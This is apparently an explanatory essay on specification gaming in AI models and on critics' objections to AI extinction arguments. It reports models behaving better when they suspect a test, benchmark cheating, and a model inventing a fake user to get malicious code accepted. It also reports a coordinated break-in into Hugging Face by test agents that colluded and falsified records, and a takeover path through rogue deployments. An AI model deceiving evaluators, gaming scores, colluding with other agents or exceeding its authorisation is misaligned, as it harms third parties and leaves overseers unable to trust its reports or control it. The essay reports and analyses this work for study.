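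However, Mythos 5.2 also said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested. Anthropic says this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (Cheema, 2026) cites a measure based on the model's internal activity. Mythos 5.2 appeared to treat the situation as a test, and to let this shape a choice, in 43% of audited conversations, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. Cheema objects that Anthropic published little about which way the suspicion changed behaviour, or by how much.

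One small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task that tempted models to cheat and added a line saying it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Cheating by Fable 5.2 fell from 34% of attempts to 7%, while cheating by Fable 5.1 barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The newer model cheated less even without the added line. The experiment covered one artificial task and took only a couple of days, so the exact figures may not generalise.

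A simple calculation shows how much suspicion would have to explain. Suppose that Mythos 5.2 suspects a test in a share *q* of sandbox scenarios and never leaves the sandbox when it does. Suppose also that it otherwise behaves exactly like Mythos 5. The measured rate would then be

(1 − *q*) × 39%.

This comes to 3.1% if *q* is about 92%, and suspicion would then account for the whole improvement. If *q* were 43%, the rate would be about 22%, and something else, such as better training, would have to account for the rest. The 43% in Anthropic's audit came from different conversations, so it cannot show which case is closer to the truth.

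Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested in an evaluation where it invented a second user to get its malicious code accepted. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two organisations disagree over whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they realised they were being tested.

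A model that rarely misbehaves in one way can still misbehave in others. Peralice at first thought that a scoring program had wrongly flagged some of Fable 5.2's honest solutions, but then found that the model's descriptions gave slightly different numbers from its code, and that the difference mattered. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, more often asserting things it knew to be false when instructed to. A fall in sandbox breaches is good evidence that models breach sandboxes less often, but weaker evidence that they are less prone to misbehave in general.

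### More elaborate exploits

Premise 3 is mainly about the size and concealment of exploits, so mixed results on frequency don't refute it. The evidence for increases in size and concealment is more consistent. MIRI lists several cases from 2026. In March, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had sometimes identified the benchmark it was taking and searched for the answers, succeeding twice and failing 16 times. In June, METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on its standard software tasks more often than any other public model it had evaluated that way. METR no longer regarded the results as a robust measure of the model's abilities. When developers blocked one route to an answer, agents often tried another.

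MIRI chose these cases to illustrate a danger it has long warned about, and nobody appears to have scored a random sample of exploits from each generation of models for complexity. Exploits have also grown more complex partly because newer systems have more opportunity. The boat-racing agent could only steer a boat, whereas a present-day agent may have web access, programming tools and days in which to use them. But even without a careful count, there is good reason to expect the pattern to continue, because writing an elaborate exploit takes much the same abilities as writing an elaborate program. A model that gains those abilities can do both, and whether it writes exploits depends on its propensity to do so.

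Concealment is harder to assess because researchers can only count the cases they find. In Thaman's benchmark, 72% of gaming episodes by models with visible reasoning included an explicit rationale for the shortcut, often presented as ordinary efficiency. A monitor that relied on such statements would miss the other 28%. The models weren't necessarily hiding anything in those episodes, since written reasoning can omit a motive without any attempt to deceive. The strongest evidence of deliberate concealment is one incident.

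### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI invited three outside researchers to examine the records: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They published their findings in August in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

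The incident began with a benchmark called ExploitGym. To complete a task, an agent had to exploit a specified weakness in a piece of software and retrieve hidden data as proof. On 8 July OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks, intending each to work alone. The agents ran on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal model that OpenAI called highly persistent. The benchmark's developers had unintentionally included some impossible tasks, in which the specified weakness could not be exploited. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some discovered they could leave messages for one another.

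That evening one agent set up a message board to ask for help with an impossible task. Within a few hours more than 50 agents had joined and sent over a thousand messages. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

The agents quickly found a general way to produce the right answers. They did not rely on it because they believed the scorer would also read the record of their work and disqualify answers obtained in an unintended way. Instead, they spent days trying to defeat this check. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI had not implemented it, so the agents could already have cheated successfully.

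This became a large collective project. One agent acted as coordinator and, while active, sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, 9 had received work that traced back to it. Some agents took part in experiments that risked ruining their own scores to gain information for the others. Recruiters looked for agents with little budget left and sometimes pressed them hard to volunteer.

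The attack grew out of this project. On 10 July the agents began trying to get into Hugging Face, hoping records of other ExploitGym runs would reveal how the scoring worked. They broke in on 11 July, and by that afternoon about 700 agents were taking part. Their written reasoning shows they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. They joined because they expected it to help the board's research into cheating, and because they were generally inclined to help other agents. Activity dropped on 12 July, when many runs ended and the remaining agents had found little to help them trick the scorer.

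At least 20% of the agents studied also showed clear interest in falsifying the record of what they had done, and about 7% of the records that the investigators evaluated contained false entries. The false entries they found were small tests. In every case they saw, the agents' stated aim was to fool the automated scorer, not a person, but people reviewing the incident had to rely on the same records.

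The investigation had significant limits. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and concentrated on 7 to 13 July, leaving out earlier incidents during training. They had about 1,300 agent records as well as the messages, but some of the relevant communication was missing. There was so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. Wijk and colleagues say they knew their report might discourage companies from inviting outside investigators and that this influenced some drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

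The incident gives no simple rate of misbehaviour. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, no more than about 6% of them used the board. But of the 533 agents active on the board while the attack was gathering pace, more than 90% joined the attack. Most of the agents that didn't use the board presumably never found it, so the 6% figure reveals little about what they would have done there. The 90% figure doesn't describe a typical agent either, because the board attracted agents already looking for ways to cheat.

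### Competing explanations of the attack

After the investigation, Cotra gave a personal view of the attack, comparing it with the typical publicly known case of gaming from six months earlier, in which a single agent edited a test or opened an answer file. Taking that case as the starting point, Cotra wrote that the attack felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Cotra compared the number of agents, how well they cooperated, how ambitious and long-lasting their projects were, and how far they went to deceive.

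When readers asked how a takeover could come so soon, Cotra explained that within six months, leading agents would probably be able to set up a "rogue deployment", copies of an AI that keep running inside a company without its knowledge. These copies could then weaken the company's monitoring and bring newer, more capable models into the group. Eventually they could control the company's AI development, at a time when governments and armies might depend on its systems. Cotra called these later steps plausible but did not predict that they would all happen within six months.

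The attack supports part of this forecast. Earlier cases mostly involved one system pursuing its own score. In the attack, agents gave up their own chances to advance a shared project, and the project outlasted individual agents. This behaviour is hard to explain if each agent was only maximising its own result. Cotra also notes that the agents were not trying very hard to escape human notice. With a different target, they might have put the same effort into hiding from the company.

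The claim about being halfway is much weaker, because nobody has defined the scale. The number of agents, for example, went from 1 to about 1,200 in six months. Adding the same amount again would give about 2,400 agents six months later, while multiplying by the same factor would give about 1.4 million. The two data points fit either pattern, and they also fit a one-off event after which the number falls back. The claim also compares a typical early case with the most extreme later one, which would make the change look steep even if ordinary behaviour had hardly changed.

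The attack also differed from a takeover because the agents were trying to pass a test, and they focused less on Hugging Face when it didn't help. A covert deployment would require agents to keep pursuing some goal after their assigned tasks had ended. Cotra's forecast of this capability runs to around the end of February 2027. Controlled tests could check whether agents can do this, but a company's failure to find a covert deployment would prove little, since a successful one would be hidden.

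In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Newport (2026) attributes the attack to recklessness, which he compares to sending experimental self-driving cars onto a motorway in the hope that one will avoid crashing long enough to win a contest. He argues that millions of software developers use similar agents with few problems, so he blames the way OpenAI set up its experiments. He expects "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk". On this view, further attacks should come mostly from careless experiments and become rarer if companies behave responsibly.

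Some of Anthropic's evidence fits Newport's view. After Claude models entered real outside systems during security tests, the company searched about 481 million transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. All four came from tests by the same outside partner, which had mistakenly connected the models to the internet. Four incidents amount to about one per 120 million transcripts, but most transcripts probably offered no opportunity for such harm. A narrower search of about 141,000 transcripts from security tests with possible internet access found three incidents, or one per 47,000.

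The rate was far higher in the UK AI Security Institute's test, where testers had deliberately enabled internet access and Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions affecting real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs. Severe harm seems rare in general and much more common under permissive conditions, roughly as Newport would expect. Recklessness is a weaker explanation for the agents' cooperation on the message board, because OpenAI had tried, however poorly, to keep them apart and nobody had told them to organise.

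Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney blame the incident on OpenAI's security. In *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI* (2026), they call it a "gross failure of security governance" and argue that the models simply looked for ways to solve the test they had been given. They wrote in July, before the independent investigation revealed the message board. Their account implies that better isolation would prevent a repeat, even with more capable models.

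They also stress that a model's internal settings stay fixed while it runs, so the model that broke into Hugging Face learned nothing from doing so. This is true of a single model, but the agents built up knowledge together by leaving information on the board for others, including agents that arrived after the work had begun. Training can also carry habits forward. According to MIRI, OpenAI's models had been exploiting an internal system for more than two months during training, and when OpenAI discovered this, it closed the weaknesses and continued training. Successful exploitation during that period could have made similar behaviour more likely later.

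These accounts overlap more than their wording suggests. Weak containment can give a dangerous propensity the opportunity to do harm, and a company can be negligent in testing a system that is hard to control. The accounts differ over what should happen when either containment or propensity changes and the other stays fixed. The measured rate fell from 39% to 3.1% between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2, whereas different models should behave much alike in the same weak sandbox if containment explains nearly everything. The fall therefore counts against an explanation based on security alone. It also counts against a steady rise in dangerous propensity, unless suspicion of the test produced most of it.

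The Hugging Face attack cannot establish a trend on its own. The 700 attackers shared information, answered the same calls for help and influenced one another's decisions, so statistically they are closer to one observation than to 700. The attack also came to light because it was extreme, and as the number of runs grows, the worst case will tend to get worse even if the average run does not. A single case is enough to show that agents of this generation can coordinate a large attack in pursuit of a test score. Estimating how that danger changes with capability would require testing successive models repeatedly under the same conditions, including conditions that the models do not recognise as a test.

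## What do critics mean when they call extinction arguments speculative?

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were existing systems, and investigators could read records of what they did. The last two premises of the argument from specification gaming concern systems that nobody has tested. The premises are that far more capable AI is coming soon, and that it could defeat human control and cause catastrophe. Critics often dismiss them as speculative, but use the word for at least five different complaints.

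| Complaint | What it mainly targets | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| No superintelligent system exists. | Premises 4 and 5 | Evidence that present systems already have the properties that matter |
| Nobody knows how to build one. | Premise 4 | A known method, or a reason to think developers can succeed without one |
| Nobody has specified how it would cause extinction. | Premise 5 | A causal path with plausible steps |
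| No observation could refute the claim. | Premises 3 and 5 | A result that would lead defenders to give the claim up |
| Nobody knows whether the true risk is above zero. | The conclusion | Proof that the catastrophe is possible, or that it is not |

The complaint about zero is Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's definition of speculative risk in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. All five complaints go beyond saying that extinction is unlikely. A large asteroid strike is very unlikely in any given year, but it isn't speculative, because asteroids have hit the Earth before. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues use the asteroid as an example of a known danger that society reasonably gives low priority. They call extinction by a rogue AI "purely hypothetical".

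### No such system exists

Everyone in the dispute agrees that superintelligence does not exist yet, so nobody can measure how it would behave. How much can be learned from present systems remains an open question, and the answer depends on whether they already share the properties that would make a superintelligence dangerous.

One such property is having wants. In January 2025, Timothy Gowers recorded a three-hour conversation, never released, with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, in which Gowers relied on the objection that AI may not want anything. Gowers finds it disheartening when people who deny climate change repeat an objection that was answered long ago, and he came to see that he had been doing much the same about AI. He asks people who dismiss the risk for such reasons to find answers to the usual replies, but he doesn't argue for any particular level of risk.

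Gowers's reply depends on what "want" means. Cheung quotes his definition, "outward behaviour that it is reasonable to think of as fulfilling aims", in *Anthropomorphize AI, but first learn what ‘AI wants’ means*. The aims come from training, and the definition doesn't require feelings. Gowers considers the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents proof beyond reasonable doubt that AI can have wants of this kind. The record of the attack supports him. Agents spent days pursuing a way to cheat, recruited others and changed their plans when an approach failed. It would be hard to describe this behaviour without mentioning an aim.

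The definition sets a low bar, however. A chess program also behaves as if it wants to win, and nobody fears it. Cheung summarises Gowers's reasoning as a product of three probabilities:

P(doom) = P(*W*) × P(*K* | *W*) × P(*A* | *K*, *W*),

where *W* stands for AI having any wants, *K* for its wanting people dead, and *A* for its being capable of killing them. Gowers puts the first factor at "basically 100%", which disposes of his original objection but says nothing about the other two. If each of those were 10%, the product would be 1%, and if each were 50%, it would be 25%. *K* also has to cover an AI that kills people as a means to some other goal, or as a side effect, since few of the alarmed expect AI to hate anyone.

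Critics have therefore moved to a harder question, whether greater intelligence brings a desire for power. Shermer (2026) asks it in *AI Doomsday Predictions Don’t Add Up*, when introducing an interview with the psychologist Steven Pinker. The Hugging Face agents sought access to other people's computers, which is a kind of power, but only as a means of passing a test. Their behaviour shows that present systems can pursue aims at length, but not that more capable ones would pursue lasting control.

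### Nobody knows how to build one

Anandi Hattiangadi, a philosopher at the Institute for Future Studies in Stockholm, made this complaint in a video clip in 2026. Her colleague Olle Häggström, a mathematician, quotes her at length in order to reply. Her argument has six steps:

1. The scenarios in question require AI to become smarter than humans. Hattiangadi sets aside cases in which people misuse AI or AI causes harm by accident.
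2. The claim that this is likely by 2030 depends on recursive self-improvement.
3. For recursive self-improvement to get that far, machines must carry out some operations that produce a machine smarter than humans.
4. Nobody can say exactly what those operations are. Anyone who could would already have built the machine.
5. It is therefore "purely speculative" that machines will soon be able to build machines smarter than humans.
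6. Since the doom scenarios depend on this, there is no rational basis for concern.

Häggström (2026), in *Against radical skepticism about future technologies*, finds the critics' conclusion ambiguous. It could mean that the probability of smarter-than-human AI by 2030 is negligible, or that people should ignore the possibility whatever its probability. He thinks the argument fails on both readings because the only fact it uses about AI is that the technology does not exist yet. If it worked, it would rule out concern about every uninvented technology and undermine economists' growth forecasts, since most of the growth they predict comes from new and improved technology.

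Häggström's main examples come from nuclear physics. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the discoverer of the atomic nucleus, said that anyone looking for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine". The next day Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. In August 1939 Szilard and Albert Einstein warned President Franklin Roosevelt in a letter that nuclear weapons might be possible, although nobody had built one or could have given exact instructions for doing so. Häggström says that by Hattiangadi's reasoning, Rutherford's dismissal was justified and the letter had no rational basis.

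Two other steps in the argument are weak. Premise 2 concerns what is likely by 2030, but the conclusion has no date. Refuting the 2030 forecast would leave open whether AI will surpass humans in 2035 or 2050. Premise 4 is weak because developers don't need to specify the operations that a neural network will perform. They choose a design, a body of data and a score, and training finds the operations. Nobody could have specified the steps by which a language model composes a sonnet, yet several companies have built models that do it. Developers might produce a smarter-than-human system in the same way, without understanding it. Present training methods may still fail to produce one, but developers' ignorance of the operations doesn't prove that they will.

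A defender of Hattiangadi could reply that nuclear weapons were never speculative in the way superintelligence is. By August 1939 physicists had split uranium and found that each split released more than one neutron, so they could explain why a chain reaction might work. They could also use their theory to rule out disasters. Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), the text of a talk, describes how physicists at Los Alamos in 1945 considered whether an atomic test might set the atmosphere on fire by fusing nitrogen nuclei. They calculated that the margin of safety was satisfactory, and they trusted the result because they understood the laws of nuclear reactions fairly well. Nobody has a comparable theory of intelligence that would give the conditions for runaway self-improvement.

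This reply works better for 1939 than for 1933. When Szilard had his idea, nobody knew of an element that could sustain a chain reaction, and fission was not discovered until five years later. Concern about the technology would have been reasonable in those years, even though an essential part was missing. The lack of a theory of intelligence is not reassuring either, because without one nobody can calculate the risk from superintelligence as the Los Alamos physicists calculated the risk of igniting the atmosphere.

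The defender could also object that Häggström chose a technology that arrived. Engineers in the 1950s imagined nuclear-powered cars, and nobody built them. Even if only 5 in 100 imagined technologies ever arrive, a historian could still list the 5 that experts had wrongly dismissed. This is a good reason not to infer from Rutherford's mistake that superintelligence is likely. But the objection is incompatible with Hattiangadi's conclusion that there is "no rational basis" for assigning a probability. A low success rate supports a low probability, which evidence about a particular technology, such as heavy investment and measured progress, can then raise.

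Häggström adds that ignoring future technologies amounts to relying on trial and error. Trial and error has generally served humanity well, because when an inventor died in a crash, others could learn from it. But he argues that a superintelligence launched without the right values might leave nobody to learn from the mistake. That would be a strong reason for foresight, but the argument assumes premise 5, that such a system could defeat human control, so it can't also be evidence for that premise.

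Narayanan and Kapoor defend a more moderate limit on how far ahead to look. They write that people at the start of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have thought about what an industrial world would look like, but that trying to predict electricity or computers would have been futile. So they consider AI far more advanced than today's but don't try to look beyond it. Whether this is the right place to stop depends on how soon the later systems arrive, and Christiano thinks superintelligence may come within a few years.

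### Are key innovations missing?

Newport makes a narrower claim than Hattiangadi. He writes that nobody knows how to create superintelligence or even whether it is possible, and that if it is, it is "many, many key technical innovations away". He thinks simply scaling up language models won't be nearly enough. The companies answer that recursive self-improvement will supply the remaining steps. He regards this as a rehash of an idea that futurists have promoted since the 1960s and that lets them discuss science fiction without engaging with technical details.

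Unlike Hattiangadi's argument, this claim doesn't rule out concern about every new technology, since it could be true of superintelligence and false of nuclear weapons in 1939. It is also hard to assess, because Newport doesn't name the missing innovations in that essay. If he had said, for instance, that language models cannot plan over several days or learn from experience, researchers could check whether newer systems can. He is right that people can invoke self-improvement to skip the technical details. But a long history of premature predictions doesn't show that the latest one is premature, and Häggström points to recent technical studies of self-improvement that he considers empirically grounded, though partly speculative.

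### Pinker and Alexander on what intelligence is

The longest recent argument over these questions began on 20 September 2026, when Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, challenged Steven Pinker on X to a public debate. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) declined, arguing that formal debates are a spectator sport and a poor way to find the truth. He stood by his view that most doom scenarios are preposterous, beginning with the "paperclip maximiser", an imagined AI that is told to make paperclips and consumes human bodies as raw material.

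One of his arguments is against the idea of superintelligence itself. He accuses people alarmed about AI of treating intelligence as a quantity of power that rises from animals through dull and clever humans to AI, and finally to an all-knowing superintelligence. In his view, any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly. It is also limited by its knowledge of the world, which it can get only by observation and experiment. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly call superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized".

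In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) replied on 6 October that his argument needs only the ordinary sense of "intelligent". In that sense, he argues, GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, later versions will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and at some point they will surpass humans. He also defends the idea of general intelligence with evidence from psychology. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and researchers have found similar patterns in rats, primates and birds. Among AI systems, he writes, those that translate best also tend to write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts, often without specific training in each skill.

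Most of the evidence about progress in Alexander's letter comes from Pinker's own past statements about AI. In 2022 Pinker and Alexander discussed whether larger models would overcome simple failures. The psychologist Gary Marcus had noticed that GPT-2 and GPT-3 could not reliably say how many trophies were on a table after someone put down two and added another. Alexander predicted that later versions would manage it, and by his account Pinker guessed that they would not. GPT-4 could do it. In 2023 Pinker noted that AI could not work out that a person alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon, and he doubted that it would improve exponentially. By the time of Alexander's letter, an internal OpenAI model had solved the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

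These failures count against Pinker's sense of where the limits lie. They don't quite establish Alexander's conclusion, because a quantity can keep rising without ever passing a given level. Suppose human ability is 100 on some scale, today's best model scores 60, and each new generation closes half the remaining distance to a ceiling. If the ceiling is 90, the next models would score 75, 82.5 and about 86, and later ones would keep improving without ever reaching 100. If the ceiling is 120, they would score 90 and then 105. Alexander accepts that progress will level off eventually, but sees no compelling reason to expect this at or just below the human level. A defender of Pinker would need to give such a reason, and Pinker's general point that every mechanism has limits doesn't provide one.

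Pinker's point about experiment is stronger. No system, however clever, can deduce the result of a drug trial that nobody has run. An AI can check its own ideas quickly in software and mathematics, but elsewhere it may have to wait for real-world results. Narayanan and Kapoor compare the program AlphaZero, which learned in a few hours by playing against itself, with self-driving cars, which took more than two decades because mistakes on the road are dangerous. The need for experiments is therefore an obstacle to any scenario in which an AI rapidly masters biology or manufacturing, but much less of an obstacle to one that begins with hacking.

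An AI could be dangerous without being all-knowing, and intelligence could be a useful general measure even if it doesn't confer unlimited power. In *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satire in Rand's voice, Robbins (2026) asks what the machine would be smarter at. For the argument from specification gaming, the relevant abilities are finding exploits, hiding them and getting around the people who try to stop them. A system could surpass humans at these and still be poor at much else.

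### When an "if" becomes a fact

Ethicists had a similar dispute about nanotechnology almost twenty years earlier. In *If and Then*, a 2007 critique of what he called speculative nanoethics, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann objected to a common pattern of argument. A writer starts with a mere possibility, such as "if nanotechnology allowed people to live for centuries", and moves to a consequence that seems to demand attention now, such as the need to decide who should get the treatment. The writer thus treats something that may never happen as a problem society already has.

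This is a sound warning about how people use conditional claims. Write *S* for the arrival of superintelligence within some period and *C* for catastrophe caused by it. Then

P(*C*) = P(*S*) × P(*C* | *S*).

Someone who thinks catastrophe is 50% likely if superintelligence arrives, and that its arrival is 20% likely, should put the chance of such a catastrophe at 10%. Repeating the 50% without the condition makes the danger sound five times as great. Christiano's estimate of roughly 50% for an AI takeover within three years can be misused in the same way, because it assumes that development continues as fast as possible. If a headline omits that assumption, readers may mistake a warning about one course of action for an unconditional prediction.

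The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied in 2008 in *Ethics, Speculation, and Values*. She argued that keeping speculative scenarios out of ethical debate would leave society ill-prepared for problems that later became real. Thinking about what future technology might do can also help people work out what they value most and how to achieve it, even if the technology never arrives.

Her reply is largely compatible with Nordmann's objection. People can prepare for a possibility without pretending that it is certain, just as a city can plan for a flood that will probably not come this year. Nordmann's objection applies only to careless statements of the extinction argument. A careful statement has to defend P(*S*) and P(*C* | *S*) separately, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other. For example, Alexander's comparison of successive GPT models is relevant to whether superintelligence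 will arrive but has little relevance to whether it would be lethal.

### How would it cause extinction?

Some critics grant that superintelligence might arrive and ask what it would then do. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, begins with a standard formula for risk:

*R* = *H* × *E* × *V*.

Here *H* is the probability of some hazard, *E* is the value of what is exposed to it, and *V* is how vulnerable the exposed thing is. For extinction, the exposure is clear because it includes every human life after some date. Benthall complains that the hazard is unclear because "AI" is too imprecise a term for anyone to know what event to worry about. Someone who warns about earthquakes can name the event and explain how it brings down buildings. To make a comparable claim about AI, they would need to specify what kind of system does what,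 and why people could not withstand it.

Richards and colleagues turn to biology for the steps they find missing from extinction arguments. They write that one species drives another to extinction by competing with it for resources, by hunting or over-consuming it, or by changing its environment. AI, they argue, does not compete with people for resources, because people supply its energy, chips and networks. It cannot hunt anyone unless somebody gives it control of weapons. Its effect on the climate depends on how many data centres people build and how they power them. A superintelligence would presumably recognise that it needed people and try to preserve them. It could do without them only once mining, shipping, power generation, chip-making and data-centre construction were fully automated, which depends on robotics as well as software, and people could intervene at each step towards that.

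But this protection lasts only as long as AI depends on people. AI 2027, a scenario that Alexander co-wrote, describes an AI that cooperates until it no longer needs them. It appears safe and makes the world rich while factories spread, and then kills almost everyone with biological weapons. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, Pinker (2026) opened his reply of 23 November by quoting this scene. According to Robbins, Pinker regards AI's reliance on human-made chips and electricity as a safeguard against an apocalypse, while Alexander expects people to hand control over. They disagree more about whether people would notice the danger and stop in time than about what machines need.

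Richards and colleagues also consider an AI that persuades people to build power plants or deploy weapons for it. They recommend working on present-day manipulation, such as scams, because speculation about a superintelligence's tactics gives regulators nothing concrete to do. This is sensible advice about where to start, but it doesn't rule out an AI persuading people in this way. Claude Mythos 5 invented a second user to vouch for malicious code, which was a small, real example of an AI trying to get past people by deceiving them.

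People who worry about extinction often reply that nobody should expect a detailed account of how AI would cause it. A beginner who plays chess against a grandmaster can be confident of losing without knowing which moves will beat them. The comparison is useful, but it overstates their case because chess players begin with equal pieces and known rules. An AI would begin without hands, factories or legal authority, and nobody knows how far intelligence alone can make up for that.

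Critics can also put the alarmed in an unfair position. A vague account is open to the charge that it specifies no path, while a detailed one such as AI 2027 looks far-fetched because every extra detail makes it less likely. Ten steps that are each 90% likely, given the ones before, will all occur only about 35% of the time. But a low probability for one story doesn't put a ceiling on the total. If there were 50 independent paths with a 1% chance each, the chance of at least one would be

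1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39%.

Nobody has shown that there are 50 such paths, or that they are independent. Many would share steps, such as evading detection or gaining control of factories, and would fail together if people could reliably prevent those steps. AI Impacts avoids the problem of detail by presenting the basic case as general claims with reasons for each. This makes it easier to see where a critic disagrees, but leaves the physical events unspecified.

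Extinction is also harder to bring about than loss of control. In AI 2027, drones have to track down the survivors in bunkers and on submarines. An AI that took power might have no reason to do this, so evidence that AI could defeat human control supports a prediction of extinction only if the AI would also have a reason to kill everyone. The critics' demand for a path is most justified at this last step, from loss of control to extinction. Richards and colleagues accept that extinction by a superintelligence is "not an impossibility", but argue that the path to it is long, visible and improbable.

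### Could any observation count against it?

Some people who take the danger seriously also complain that extinction claims cannot be tested. In *A simple argument that AI poses nontrivial danger*, an essay on a personal website, the writer objects that many arguments for extinction assume far too much, leave the assumptions unstated and end up "not even unfalsifiable". The writer prefers to assume as little as possible, and worries that arguments that don't match the eventual dangers could draw scrutiny away from those dangers.

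Extinction is an awkward thing to predict because nobody would survive to record a success. But many of the claims that lead to it are testable. Premise 3 would be in trouble if, over several generations, models gamed their tasks less, used simpler exploits and hid them less well, under conditions they did not recognise as tests. Dated forecasts are testable too, though a single failure may count for little. Suppose that one person gives superintelligence a one in three chance of arriving within a year, as Christiano did, and another gives it one in a hundred. If the year passes without it, the evidence favours the second person by a factor of

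0.99 ÷ 0.67 ≈ 1.5.

That is a modest shift. If both kept the same yearly estimates and superintelligence did not arrive for five years, the factor would be about 7.

The complaint does apply to one way of defending the argument. If bad behaviour in tests shows that AI is dangerous, and good behaviour shows only that AI has learned what its testers want, then no test result can reassure anyone. This suspicion about good behaviour may well be correct, and Fable 5.2 did cheat much less when a task mentioned a benchmark. But people who hold it should say what else would change their minds, such as evidence from a model's internal workings or a long record of its behaviour in situations that gave no sign of being tests. Otherwise, good behaviour can't count against their view. Bad behaviour should also count for less than they suppose, because it is weak evidence of danger if even a safe model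 would almost certainly misbehave in some test.

Critics can avoid refutation as well. Alexander complains that Pinker kept his general view after the particular limits he had pointed to disappeared. Newport does not name the innovations he considers key, so he could say of any advance that it was not one of them. A critic who predicted that present methods could never master a specific task would risk being wrong, and would learn more if the prediction held.

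### A risk that might be zero

Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative when people do not know whether the true risk is zero. The risk that a nuclear bomb would ignite the atmosphere was speculative until the Los Alamos physicists did their calculation. Extinction by AI also fits the definition. Nobody may be able to build a superintelligence, or people may always be able to control one, and in either case the true risk would be zero. When Richards and colleagues call extinction scientifically possible, they mean that no known law of nature forbids it. People who worried about igniting the atmosphere could have said the same before the calculation.

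Not knowing whether a risk is zero is different from having reason to think that it is. Suppose that a person thinks it 60% likely that the true risk is zero and 40% likely that it is 10%. Leaving aside whether anyone can justify such numbers, the person's overall estimate should be

0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10% = 4%.

The estimate is speculative in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense, and further research might move it to zero or to 10%. Rounding it down to zero before that research is done would ignore the 40%. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to make reducing uncertainty a major goal of policy, not to ignore such risks. That goal makes sense only if the answer could turn out either way.

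Richards and colleagues fear that this kind of reasoning leads to a version of Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because even a tiny chance of eternal damnation outweighs everything else. If extinction counts as infinitely bad, any probability above zero makes it more important than every other problem, and reasoned debate ends. The objection is right about infinite harms, but people can worry about extinction without treating it as infinitely bad. Gowers calculates that lowering the chance of extinction by 0.1% would save more than eight million lives in expectation, or 0.1% of the world's population. That number is large but finite, so people can compare it with what other efforts would achieve. If the true risk is zero, however, nobody can reduce it, so the effort would save no lives.

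### Which complaints have answers?

If wanting means pursuing an aim, evidence now shows that AI can want things, contrary to one objection critics have raised. Language models can also now do several of the things Pinker gave as examples of what they could not do. Critics can still argue, as Newport does, that some other ability is missing, but they now need to name that ability and explain why present methods cannot produce it.

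Hattiangadi's argument fails even without new evidence about AI, because Häggström's examples show that people can reasonably worry about a machine before anyone knows how to make it. So does the idea that a conditional claim deserves no attention, although Nordmann's warning against dropping the condition still applies to many public statements of the risk. People have described paths to extinction, but there is still little evidence for the steps from controlling computers to controlling factories and weapons, and from there to killing everyone.

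Critics are right that the argument is untestable if its defenders dismiss every good result as deception. But the claim that specification gaming gets worse as models become more capable can be tested. Experiments on present models cannot settle whether the true risk is zero, because they cannot show that a superintelligence is possible to build, even if every present model cheats, or that it would be safe if none do.

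## Does concern about future AI draw attention away from present harms?

Many critics would object to talk of extinction even if nobody could say how likely it is, because they think the talk itself does damage now. Their case, known as the distraction argument, has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People have limited attention, money and legislative time to spend on AI.
2. Talk of extinction takes a large share of these.
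3. Much of that share would otherwise have gone to harms that AI already causes.
4. The people who suffer those harms therefore lose by it.

Critics often leave the third premise unstated, but the conclusion depends on it. Suppose that attention to AI totals 100 units, with 10 going to extinction and 90 to present harms. If extinction's share rises to 30% and the total stays the same, present harms get 70. If the total also rises to 150, they get 105. But a popular new product might have raised the total to 140 without any warnings about extinction, with extinction's share still at 10%. Present harms would then have received 126 units, so the warnings would have reduced attention to them by 21 units even though it grew from 90 to 105. To test the argument, researchers need to know how much attention present harms would have received without the warnings, not just whether it rose or fell.

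### From the 2023 open letters to the autumn of 2026

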